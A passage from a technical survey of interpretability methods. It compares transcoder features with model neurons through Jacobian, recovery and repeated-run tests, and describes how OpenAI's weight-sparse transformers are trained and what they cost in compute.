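Jacobian matching has worked in Olah's toy model, but the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes it only as a proposed solution. Measurements on real transcoders suggest that they could match Jacobians better. In late layers of Gemma 3, for instance, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders matched the layer's Jacobian less well than the layer's own neurons did.

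Lindsey and colleagues tried changing the architecture. Their method replaces an MLP layer with a sparse mixture of linear transforms:

f(x) = Σ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) · UₜVₜx

Each unit t is active only when its condition is met, and it then applies a matrix UₜVₜ to the whole input. These matrices had ranks from 32 to 512, whereas a transcoder feature always writes in one direction, so a few active units can make many outputs respond differently to different inputs. On the 18-layer research model, mixtures of these units matched the original layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did at the same L0.

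But L0 counts a matrix of rank 512 as one unit, even though it can do far more than one transcoder feature. The researchers found that the conditions were about as readable as transcoder features, but the matrices' effects were harder to interpret. The method may be more faithful partly because it leaves more of the computation inside units that people still have to explain.

For CLTs, Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each layer's decoder vector separately. A feature that writes equally to N layers would then receive about N times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, instead of √N times. They considered this the most promising option but had not yet tested it. In one informal trial on Qwen-3, it made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

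Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, limiting each feature to five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce compute, but a feature could still skip a step within its five layers.

Training transcoders on the model's final predictions doesn't solve the problem by itself. It can make the replacement's predictions more accurate, but it removes the requirement to match each layer's output, which is what limits divergence in Olah's argument. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trained transcoders this way and suggests comparing scores under three conditions: replacing one MLP layer at a time, replacing all of them while giving each transcoder the original model's input, and replacing all of them while letting errors pass from one transcoder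 to the next. A perfectly faithful replacement should score about the same on all three. Similar scores would still not prove faithfulness, since a transcoder that memorised only the test data could also pass.

### What interventions can catch

The main defence of circuit tracing is that researchers can test a graph by changing features in the original model, as in the "36+59=" example. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model with the original more broadly, by disturbing both and measuring how they changed. The changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the disturbance, and less in later layers. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results, so this test did not show that either kind of transcoder was clearly more faithful.

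Interventions can expose a wrong prediction, but two different mechanisms often lead to the same predicted result. In Lange's toy model, suppose a researcher suppresses the CLT feature that detects one of the yes combinations. Its decoder vectors remove the intermediate values from the first layer's output and i from the second's. If the researcher changes both outputs, i disappears because the intervention removed it. If the researcher changes only the first output, i still disappears, because the original second layer no longer receives the values from which it computes i. Both results match the CLT graph, even though the graph omits the second step.

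A better test is to hide e, f, g and h from the second layer while leaving the original inputs unchanged. The CLT graph predicts that i will remain, but in the original model it disappears. But researchers would have to suspect that the intermediate values matter before choosing this test, and the graph has no edge from those values to i. Comparing CLT graphs with per-layer graphs, or with ablations of the model's own neurons, can help researchers decide which values to test.

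Memorised features can pass an intervention test in a similar way. Subtracting the datapoint feature's contribution from the original layer's output at p removes the three outputs, as the graph predicts. Changing x₁ slightly would reveal the mistake, because only one of the three would change in the original layer. Researchers therefore need to test what activates a feature as well as what happens when they change it.

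The usual scores for graphs don't detect skipped steps either. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens, and the completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from sources other than error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four architectures on both, and its own design scores highest, at 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. But Lange's CLT reproduces both layers exactly, so its graph would have no error and would score 1 on both.

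## Transcoder features compared with neurons, repeated runs and known units

Accurate outputs and good readability scores don't show whether a transcoder's features are units that the model uses. Researchers can test this by training a transcoder on a model whose units they already know. In ordinary models, they can compare the features with the model's neurons, or with the features of a second transcoder that started from different random weights.

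### A language model with known units

Korznikov and colleagues built their sparse model for this purpose. Each of its MLP layers calculates

out = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

This is nearly the formula for a TopK transcoder with K active features, but it describes the model's own layer rather than an approximation of it. The output is a sum of at most K columns of V_out, and a researcher can look up which ones.

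The team trained 35 versions of the model with 256 channels. Each MLP layer had M neurons per channel, with M between 1 and 64, and K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. A simple formula fits the losses well (R² = 0.94):

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Lowering K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider brings it back down. The researchers suggest that larger models could also become sparse with a moderate increase in width, though this is a long extrapolation from such small models.

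The remaining experiments used the model with M = 32 and K = 8, which has 8,192 neurons per layer. An ordinary model reached about the same loss with 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth of the width. The sparse model's neurons had the description score of 0.866 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.605 for the ordinary model's. Widening the ordinary model to 8,192 neurons per layer raised its score only to 0.667, so most of the gain comes from sparsity.

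Circuits in the sparse model are small. The team searched for circuits on 16 prompts, and on 15 of them a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept 95% of the original probability. The median size was 12 neurons. But some of these circuits were far from necessary. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough for the model to predict "mirror", but "mirror" keeps 91% of its original probability when only those three are turned off.

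### How much of the model a transcoder recovers

The team then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. For each true neuron's output vector vᵢ, they found the learned decoder vector rⱼ with the highest cosine similarity, and averaged over all N neurons:

score = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, rⱼ)

Perfect recovery gives a score of 1. Random vectors would score about 0.24, because each true vector has 8,192 chances at a partial match in a space of only 256 dimensions. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder's encoder vectors also partly matched the vectors the neurons read, with a score of 0.564.

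The transcoder stayed ahead when the researchers changed the sparsity method. (Matryoshka training requires smaller, nested parts of the dictionary to reproduce the output on their own.)

| Sparsity method | Transcoder, output vectors | Transcoder, input vectors | SAE, output vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
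| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The SAE found a different set of vectors from the one that makes up the outputs, even though the outputs fit the assumption behind SAEs. Each output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed set. The SAE's vectors still reconstructed the outputs with an error of less than 4%.

A score of 0.709 is only partial recovery. If you add to the true vector another of the same length at right angles to it, the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true vector. So if all the matches were equally good, half the squared length of each learned vector would lie in directions that the neuron doesn't write to. The average could also come from a mixture of near-perfect and poor matches. The measure is also lenient, because several neurons can share one best match, and a neuron's input and output vectors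 can match two different features.

The conditions were also close to ideal. The transcoder had the right number of features, the right number active (L0) and nearly the same formula as the layer, so an essentially perfect solution existed. Training reduced the output error to about 1% but did not find that solution. In a real model nobody knows the right number of features or the right L0, so there is little reason to expect better recovery there.

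Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar in Gemma 3 4B. They trained a new MLP layer, with the same design and number of neurons (10,240) as one of the model's own, to imitate the original. The copy reached an FVU of 0.023, but only 73% of the original neurons had a close match in it (a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both input and output directions). A copy with half as many neurons had matches for 28%. Neurons with strong activations were the most likely to have a match. Incomplete recovery therefore seems to be a general problem with learning a layer by imitation, rather than one specific to transcoders.

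### How compression mixes readable neurons

Known units can also show how polysemantic neurons arise. In the ordinary layer that Korznikov and colleagues trained to imitate their sparse one, each neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. Each sparse neuron was spread over far fewer ordinary ones. While a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 ordinary neurons accounted for 80% of the ordinary layer's total average activity. The two figures are consistent, since the ordinary layer has 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse one, and 20 times 8 is 160.

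One ordinary neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon". Sparse neurons that often activated together tended to share ordinary neurons. An ordinary neuron's vectors also resembled a weighted average of the vectors of the sparse neurons it combined, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings.

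If MLP layers in large models resemble this compressed layer, a researcher can learn little from a single neuron, but a fairly small group of neurons still represents each concept. Circuits made of neurons would then be larger than circuits made of the true units, but still small compared with the whole model.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues measured how large such circuits are in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of prompts that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent", in four kinds of sentence. The behaviour m was how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form. They gave each neuron the score

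(v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

where v(x) is its activation on the prompt and v(x′) its activation on the paired prompt. The last factor is the rate at which m changes with the neuron's activation. The researchers calculated it with attention weights, normalisation factors and part of the activation function frozen, much as in a local replacement model. This method, called RelP, needs only one backward pass through the model. They then kept the k neurons with the highest scores, mean-ablated the others in the original model, and tested the circuit on new prompts.

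A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons had nearly perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. A circuit of SAE features needed to be about the same size.

Two choices explain why neurons did so much better than in earlier comparisons. First, earlier work treated the MLP layer's output channels as neurons, which gave circuits about 100 times larger. Concepts are less likely to line up with those channels because the activation function isn't applied to the channels. Second, earlier work used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of intermediate activations. With that method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features, but RelP removed the difference.

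A list of 200 neurons is not yet a readable explanation, because a circuit with few neurons can still have far too many edges for a person to follow. When the team ranked the edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, it took about 100,000 of them to keep 80% of the behaviour.

Descriptions of the neurons help in some cases. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method selected 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. The researchers hand-picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Earlier work with a cross-layer transcoder had found similar groups in a different model. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single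 "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. But more than 200 other neurons in the Dallas circuit remain unexplained.

Neurons are therefore a reasonable first choice for finding or controlling a behaviour. They need no dictionary training, and circuits made of them have no error nodes. But the study compared them only with SAEs, so it doesn't show whether transcoders would do better.

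### Transcoder features that match a single neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski approached that question by checking how many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. The models they studied have gated MLP layers, in which a neuron's activation is a product of two readings:

a = σ(g · x) · (u · x)

The vectors g and u are the neuron's two rows of input weights. The function σ is close to zero for very negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so a strongly active neuron computes roughly (g · x)(u · x). This product is strongly positive when x points along g + u and strongly negative when x points along g − u. The researchers therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. Each unit has its own reading direction, and the two have opposite writing directions.

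A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder vector matches a neuron's reading direction and its decoder vector matches the same neuron's writing direction. A match means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test. In a model with 2,560 channels, the highest cosine similarity between a vector and 20,480 random directions would usually be below 0.1, so these matches are very unlikely to occur by chance.

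The comparison covered 13 openly released transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, including two cross-layer ones. With the stricter cutoff, neuron features made up between 14% and 59% of all feature activations in the second half of the layers. Their share was more than half in 7 of the 13 transcoders. They make up a much smaller share of the dictionary because they activate more than ten times as often as other features. In a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, for example, they were 7% of the features in the later layers but 53% of the activations.

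Neuron features are usually less common in early layers. In that same transcoder, they accounted for 22% of activations in the first half of the model. In attribution graphs across nine transcoders, they made up 10% to 33% of the feature nodes in the first third of the layers and 38% to 77% in the last third. Late-layer graphs built from transcoder features therefore often consist largely of neurons.

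### Whether the other features describe the layer

Researchers can use the Jacobian to test the features that match no neuron. Each active feature adds one matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, formed from its decoder and encoder vectors, so researchers can sum the contributions of matched and unmatched features separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each sum with the original layer's Jacobian by cosine similarity, treating each matrix as one long vector.

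At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the complete transcoder scored about 0.3 on how well it captures the layer's response to small changes. The features that match a neuron scored about the same on their own. The other features scored only about 0.05, so they add almost nothing to the transcoder's score. In late layers, the MLP's own most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders, with the same number of active units.

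This result is serious evidence against those features, but it doesn't show that they are meaningless. The Jacobian describes only very small changes around one input. A feature that summarises what many neurons do together could predict the effect of a large change, such as replacing one word with another, and still score poorly. Olah noted that a layer's Jacobian may also include interference that a good explanation should leave out.

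Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching them off lowers accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same directions. Of these, 63 closely matched the output vectors of neurons, and the other 24 matched less well.

| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
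| All 87 | 30.6% |

The 24 weaker matches seem to carry information that the model can use when the 63 closer matches are missing. Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers conclude that they are artefacts of training. But the table shows that removing all 87 lowers accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone.

### Training a second transcoder

If a feature is part of the model, a second transcoder trained on the same data should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of a single feature in the other transcoder.

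| Features in dictionary | Shared by both runs | Neuron features | Both shared and neuron features | Neuron features' share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 25.0% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 20.2% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 16.3% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 19.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 12.8% |

At least about 90% of neuron features appeared in both runs, except at a dictionary size of 256,000 features. Most features that were not neuron features appeared in only one run. In the largest dictionary, the two runs shared only about 2% of all features, so widening a dictionary mostly added features that a second run would not reproduce.

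The number of neuron features can't keep growing with the dictionary, because the layer has only 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting each sign separately. Neuron features therefore fell from about 25% of the dictionary to about 1% as it grew. Their share of activations fell more slowly and less steadily.

Part of the disagreement between runs may come from incomplete training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,144 features, the encoder vectors of features that matched no neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, compared with near zero for features that matched one. When the researchers started every encoder vector near a neuron's reading direction, 92% of features ended up with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, up from 11% with random starts. The FVU rose only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21. Two very different dictionaries can therefore be almost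 equally accurate, and a feature's meaning may depend on its starting direction.

The paper's results with JumpReLU transcoders don't support the stronger claim in its summary that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the model. In one pair of runs with 262,144 features, the two runs shared 67,000 features, but only 13,000 features matched neurons, so at least 54,000 reappeared without matching any single neuron. The paper doesn't explain these features. They may be concepts that the model spreads over several neurons, or directions that this training method tends to find regardless of what the model does with them.

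Anyone who trains a transcoder can train a second one and keep only the features that appear in both. This doubles the compute, but it removes many arbitrary features without discarding every feature that differs from a neuron.

### Choosing by layer and purpose

Whether neurons or transcoder features work better depends on what a researcher wants to do with them. Neurons have the better results for reproducing a model's predictions with few active units, but they need the small trained correction mentioned earlier. With it, each layer's most active neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders in every model that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared, though not a lower FVU. Without it, the neurons did badly, with an FVU above 1 in Gemma 3 4B. The correction is a square matrix that multiplies the neurons' combined output, so it changes what each neuron adds to the layer's output but not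 when the neuron activates. Adding a trained path from the layer's input to its output, like that of a skip transcoder, reduced the FVU further but did not improve the KL.

The comparison somewhat favors the correction, because the researchers trained it partly to lower the KL divergence and did not give the released transcoders the same extra training. Still, it shows that much of the reconstruction accuracy that transcoders add has little effect on the model's predictions.

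Neurons are also good for finding a concept when a researcher has labelled examples. In Gemma 3 4B, the single best neuron did better than the single best transcoder feature on 70 of 113 classification tasks, worse on 18 and equally well on 25. The tasks covered sentiment, languages, code and other subjects. Neurons had the higher average score in all eight models.

A neuron that detects a concept well may still respond mainly to something else. Transcoders have a large advantage with very specific concepts. The researchers chose 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", found the unit in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected each pair, and looked at the text that activated that unit most strongly. This text contained the right pair 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. The size of the advantage depends on the type of transcoder.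 In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% for a plain TopK one.

Transcoder features are also easier to read than neurons across their whole range of activations. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit a new passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Even a neuron feature can be a cleaner version of its neuron, since neuron features in Gemma 3 4B typically activated only about a third as often as their neurons.

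A transcoder can have features that are easy to read where the model's neurons make sense only as a group. For example, at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Russian word for "red" activates one neuron for "red" and "transparent", another for colours in general, and a third for similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". One of the researchers' transcoders has two features that respond only to "red", and a combination of four neurons closely reproduces the decoder vector of each.

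So for late layers, it makes sense to start with neurons, treat their positive and negative activations separately, and look mainly at strong activations. A transcoder is worth adding when the neurons seem to mix concepts or when weaker activations matter. The case for transcoders is stronger in early layers, where neuron features are usually less common and specific word pairs are hard to find in single neurons. Transcoders can also make attribution graphs smaller. With 10 to 100 active units per token, more of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 4B than through neurons. This was not true of the TopK transcoders in the same test.

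Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons. They say that in practice this rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, because their layers have so many neurons. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, about half the number of features in a typical transcoder. A transcoder with 262,144 features for that layer had close matches for only about a quarter of the layer's neurons.

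## How weight-sparse transformers are trained

Researchers fit a transcoder to a model that has already been trained, so the transcoder's features can differ from the model's real units. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoid this by training a transformer in which almost all weights are zero and studying its own neurons and channels. They published the method in November 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

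The models follow the design of GPT-2, mostly with 8 layers and 2,048 channels. The training data is 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by versions of GPT-4. Ten billion of these tokens are especially simple and repetitive code, which the team hoped would make clear circuits appear even in small models.

### One training step

The models learn from the usual next-token loss. The optimiser is AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent that sets each weight's step using running averages of its recent gradients. Each training step has three parts:

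1. Calculate the gradient for every weight, including the weights at zero.
2. Change every weight by the amount AdamW gives.
3. In each matrix, keep the k entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

Larger matrices have a larger k, so that every matrix has the same fraction of nonzero weights. The table shows one step on a 3×3 matrix with k = 4.

| Before the step | AdamW's change | After the change | After zeroing |
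|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0, −0.30 | −0.02, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.78, 0.01, −0.27 | 0.78, 0, −0.27 |
| 0, 0.50, 0 | 0.15, 0.02, −0.04 | 0.15, 0.52, −0.04 | 0.15, 0.52, 0 |
| 0.12, 0, 0 | −0.03, 0.05, −0.01 | 0.09, 0.05, −0.01 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first weight in the second row becomes nonzero again because its new value, 0.15, is among the four largest. It replaces the weight in the third row that shrank from 0.12 to 0.09. The weight that rose to 0.05 goes back to zero.

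A zeroed weight can return only if a single step makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest surviving weight. The optimizer still keeps running averages of that weight's gradients, so gradients that push in the same direction for several steps change it more than gradients that keep switching direction.

AdamW divides the average gradient by √v + ε, where v is an average of the squared gradients and ε is a small constant. With the usual ε of about 10⁻⁸, even weights with tiny gradients can get fairly large updates. Gao and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so weights with gradients well below 0.1 get much smaller updates. This makes zeroed weights with large gradients the most likely to become nonzero again.

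Training starts with a dense model. The number of nonzero weights then falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. If the target is 1% and is reached halfway through training, about half the weights are still nonzero at the quarter mark, and the fall from 10% to 1% takes less than 5% of the training time.

The team also tried penalising the number of nonzero weights, with a method by Louizos and colleagues that gives each weight a random gate and learns how often the gate should be open. At every level of sparsity, this gave a slightly higher loss on a small language-modelling task than keeping the largest weights. With a strong penalty, training often closed every gate, and the model then stopped learning.

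### Learning rate and dead neurons

Sparser models need a higher learning rate, so Gao and colleagues divide the usual rate by the square root of the fraction of weights that are nonzero. The rate is 10 times the dense model's when 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, and about 32 times when 1 in 1,000 is. The higher rate also makes it easier for a zeroed weight to return in a single step. Without the adjustment, starting with a dense model brought no benefit.

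The usual learning rate rises during the first 1% of training and then declines. The team found this warm-up critical for stability at high learning rates. They also scale down any gradient with a root-mean-square above 1, which they found essential.

In the 3×3 example, the third row ends up all zeros. If each row contains one neuron's input weights, that neuron no longer responds to the text. If its output weights and bias are also zero, it can't recover. The gradients for its input weights pass through its output weights, and the gradients for its output weights are proportional to its activation, so both sets of gradients are zero.

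To reduce the number of such dead neurons, the procedure keeps at least four nonzero weights in each neuron and attention channel. In the example, a minimum of one weight per row would have kept the 0.09. But the rule raises the loss, and its effect on interpretability is unclear. It may also keep useless neurons alive, which would make a random sample of neurons look less monosemantic. Gao and colleagues aren't sure they would use it again, and their models still have many dead neurons.

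A bug made the embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors) and biases go from dense to sparse over relatively few steps in the middle of training. The team kept the bug because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse.

### Changes to the architecture

The embeddings and biases are sparse so that researchers can widen the model without adding nonzero weights. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, and the model uses separate matrices for reading tokens and predicting them. If both matrices were dense, every extra channel would add 4,096 nonzero weights.

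The models use RMSNorm to rescale the residual stream because it leaves zeros at zero. It only divides by the root-mean-square size, so (3, 0, 0) becomes (1.73, 0, 0). The more common LayerNorm first subtracts the average across channels, which turns (3, 0, 0) into (2, −1, −1).

Activations are also mildly sparse. Wherever a part of the model reads or writes, the model keeps only the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the tradeoff between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

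Each attention head has only 16 dimensions, compared with 64 in GPT-2. The team's impression is that small heads are closer to monosemantic, although they run less efficiently. Some models also have attention sinks. A head's attention weights normally add up to 1, so it has to copy information from somewhere even when nothing relevant is present. A sink adds a learned constant b to the calculation:

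αₛ = exp(scoreₛ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(scoreᵣ))

The sum runs over all positions r that the head can attend to. When every score is far below b, all the attention weights are close to zero and the head outputs almost nothing. The team found that sinks gave cleaner attention circuits with little effect on the loss.

One part of the model remains dense, a table of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers that scores each possible next token based only on the current token. The model adds these scores to its predictions. Each of the 4.2 million numbers is easy to interpret because it concerns one pair of tokens. The table lowers the loss, and the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow one another.

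### Why few connections should discourage superposition

Superposition saves channels but uses more weights. In the earlier clock-face example, three concepts share two channels. Reading concept A, which points straight up, takes one weight, while B and C take two each, for a total of five. If each concept had its own channel, reading all three would take only three weights.

Channels are scarce in a dense model, but every connection is available, so the model can easily use the extra weights needed to spread a concept over many channels. A weight-sparse model has plenty of channels but few nonzero weights. With 2,048 channels and 1% of weights nonzero, an average neuron has about 20 input weights and 20 output weights, which fits the "few dozen" connections per neuron in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). A neuron with 20 input weights couldn't fully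 read a concept spread over 50 channels.

Another advantage of weight sparsity, according to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, is that it ensures there are no interference weights, the useless or harmful connections that Turner and colleagues found between transcoder features. This is true of the connections that training has set to zero, but a surviving weight can still be useless. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off single weights in several models, including one from Gao and colleagues in which about 99% of the weights are zero. In every model, some weights changed the loss by more than 0.001 and others by less than a millionth, which is too little to distinguish from noise.

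The evidence that sparse weights reduce superposition is partly indirect. Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the residual stream rose as weights became sparser. Kurtosis measures how far activations are concentrated in a few large values. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Normally distributed values have a kurtosis of 3, while a channel that is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98.

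The kurtosis result fits the argument about superposition but is weak support for it. We would expect higher kurtosis if each channel represented fewer concepts, since most concepts are absent from most tokens. But we would also expect it if each channel simply received fewer contributions. A channel's value is a sum of contributions from many neurons and heads, and sums of many independent contributions tend towards a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If a channel received a tenth as many contributions of the same kind, its kurtosis would exceed 3 by ten times as much, even if the neurons were as polysemantic as before.

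### Capability against circuit size

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size shrinks its circuits but raises its pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improves both measures and leaves each neuron with fewer connections. For example, doubling the number of channels also doubles the number of neurons, so each neuron has half as many connections on average. The team kept the number of layers constant in these experiments, so the results don't show whether deeper models would improve in the same way.

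Training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so the team saw no overall improvement in the tradeoff between the two.

Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in 2026. Even the smallest GPT-2 model has about 124 million weights, nearly all nonzero.

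### Where the extra compute goes

Sparse models need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as comparable dense models. A major cause is that GPUs get most of their speed from tensor cores, which multiply dense blocks of numbers. Keeping only the largest weights in a matrix leaves the nonzero weights scattered in no regular pattern, which is called unstructured sparsity. The simplest way to use such a matrix is to treat it as dense and multiply all the zeros too. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted.

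A GPU's other cores can skip the zeros, but they are much slower. On Nvidia's H100, the tensor cores can do about 989 trillion operations per second and the other cores about 60 trillion, so skipping zeros could save time only if fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. In practice, the team found it faster only below 1%, because fetching scattered numbers from memory is also slow. If the running time is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, multiplying by a matrix with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 would be at most about 10 times as fast as with the dense method.

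Sparse weights can speed up only part of each training step. For each weight matrix, a step needs three multiplications of about the same size: one for the layer's output, one for the gradient with respect to its input, and one for the gradient with respect to its weights. Sparse weights reduce the computation for the first two, but the third multiplies two dense matrices. The method needs the resulting dense gradient to determine which zeroed weights should become nonzero again. Even if the first two multiplications took no time, training would be at most three times as fast.

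AdamW also keeps running averages for every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Keeping only the most important averages made training noticeably worse. The model also stays fairly dense for much of the first half of training, so there are fewer zeros to skip. This may be avoidable, because some schedules that made the model sparse faster reached a similar final loss.

Dead neurons also waste compute, and Gao and colleagues think better ways of restarting them would help. Finding the largest values takes significant time too, but the team wrote much faster code for this step. They didn't rebuild their training code around sparse operations, because they wanted to be able to change it quickly.

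Gao and colleagues doubt that special hardware could close the efficiency gap. A chip for unstructured sparsity would need wiring that can send any weight to any arithmetic unit, which leaves less space for the arithmetic units. They don't expect to reach the most capable models this way, so they hope to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. That model might contain patterns that also occur in larger dense models. To get around the inefficiency, OpenAI suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones.

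### Later attempts to reduce the cost

Later code has made weight-sparse training faster, but not nearly enough to offset the extra compute that sparsity requires. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, came with code that supports several GPUs and trained about three times as fast in the author's tests. Its models are still small and are trained on simple stories. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, a model by Drori with a sparse core and a dense output layer loses less capability than a fully sparse one.

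Other researchers use less sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) extracts its circuit graphs from small models with 75% of their weights set to zero, partly to keep the graphs readable while still getting good accuracy.

Sparse activations are easier to speed up, but the gains are modest. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents GPU code that exploits inactive neurons. The code made a 2-billion-parameter model run 20.5% faster and train 21.9% more efficiently.

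Another option is to add sparsity after ordinary pretraining. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention patterns while keeping the original pretraining loss. It suggests combining the method with sparse weights.

Gao and colleagues are also interested in weight-sparse mixture-of-experts models. Because each token goes through only a few experts, such a model could have more nonzero weights without using all of them for every token. GPUs can skip a whole expert much more easily than they can skip scattered weights.

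*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses experts to build a very wide MLP layer in which few neurons are active. Its model, MoE-X, predicts text better than GPT-2, and the paper reports that it is more interpretable than SAE features. But only the activations are sparse, so a neuron can still have many connections.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to weight sparsity. Each layer of the model has 768 experts with eight neurons each. An expert's eight neurons all write to a single channel, which no other expert in the layer writes to. Each neuron therefore has one output weight, compared with 768 in a dense layer of the same width, but it still reads all 768 channels. Only 38 experts run on each token.

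The team compared this design with a dense model and a standard mixture of experts, with about the same compute per token and 10 billion training tokens for each. To measure readability, they had a language model describe each channel from passages where the MLP layer wrote strongly to it. The score is how much better this description fits new passages for the same channel than descriptions of other channels do.

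| Model | Total weights | Multiplications per token | Loss | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |

The new design is more readable than the dense model and has a slightly lower loss, without the large compute penalty of unstructured sparsity. But the dense model is a weak baseline because matching the compute left it with only 455 neurons per layer, while GPT-2 has four times as many neurons as channels. The new design's loss is also about 0.2 higher than that of the standard mixture of experts. The readability score covers only one trained model of each kind and doesn't measure how many connections a circuit would need.

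The standard mixture's experts can be readable despite its low score. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that whole experts in such models are often specialised enough to label in words, for example as handling LaTeX, a typesetting language. But the experts all write to the same channels, so those channels can still be hard to read.

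## Finding circuits in weight-sparse transformers by pruning

Even a very sparse model can have millions of nonzero weights, so researchers need a way to find the few that matter for a particular behaviour. Gao and colleagues do this by pruning. They search for the smallest set of nodes that can still perform a task when all the other nodes are ablated.

### Twenty tasks with two possible answers

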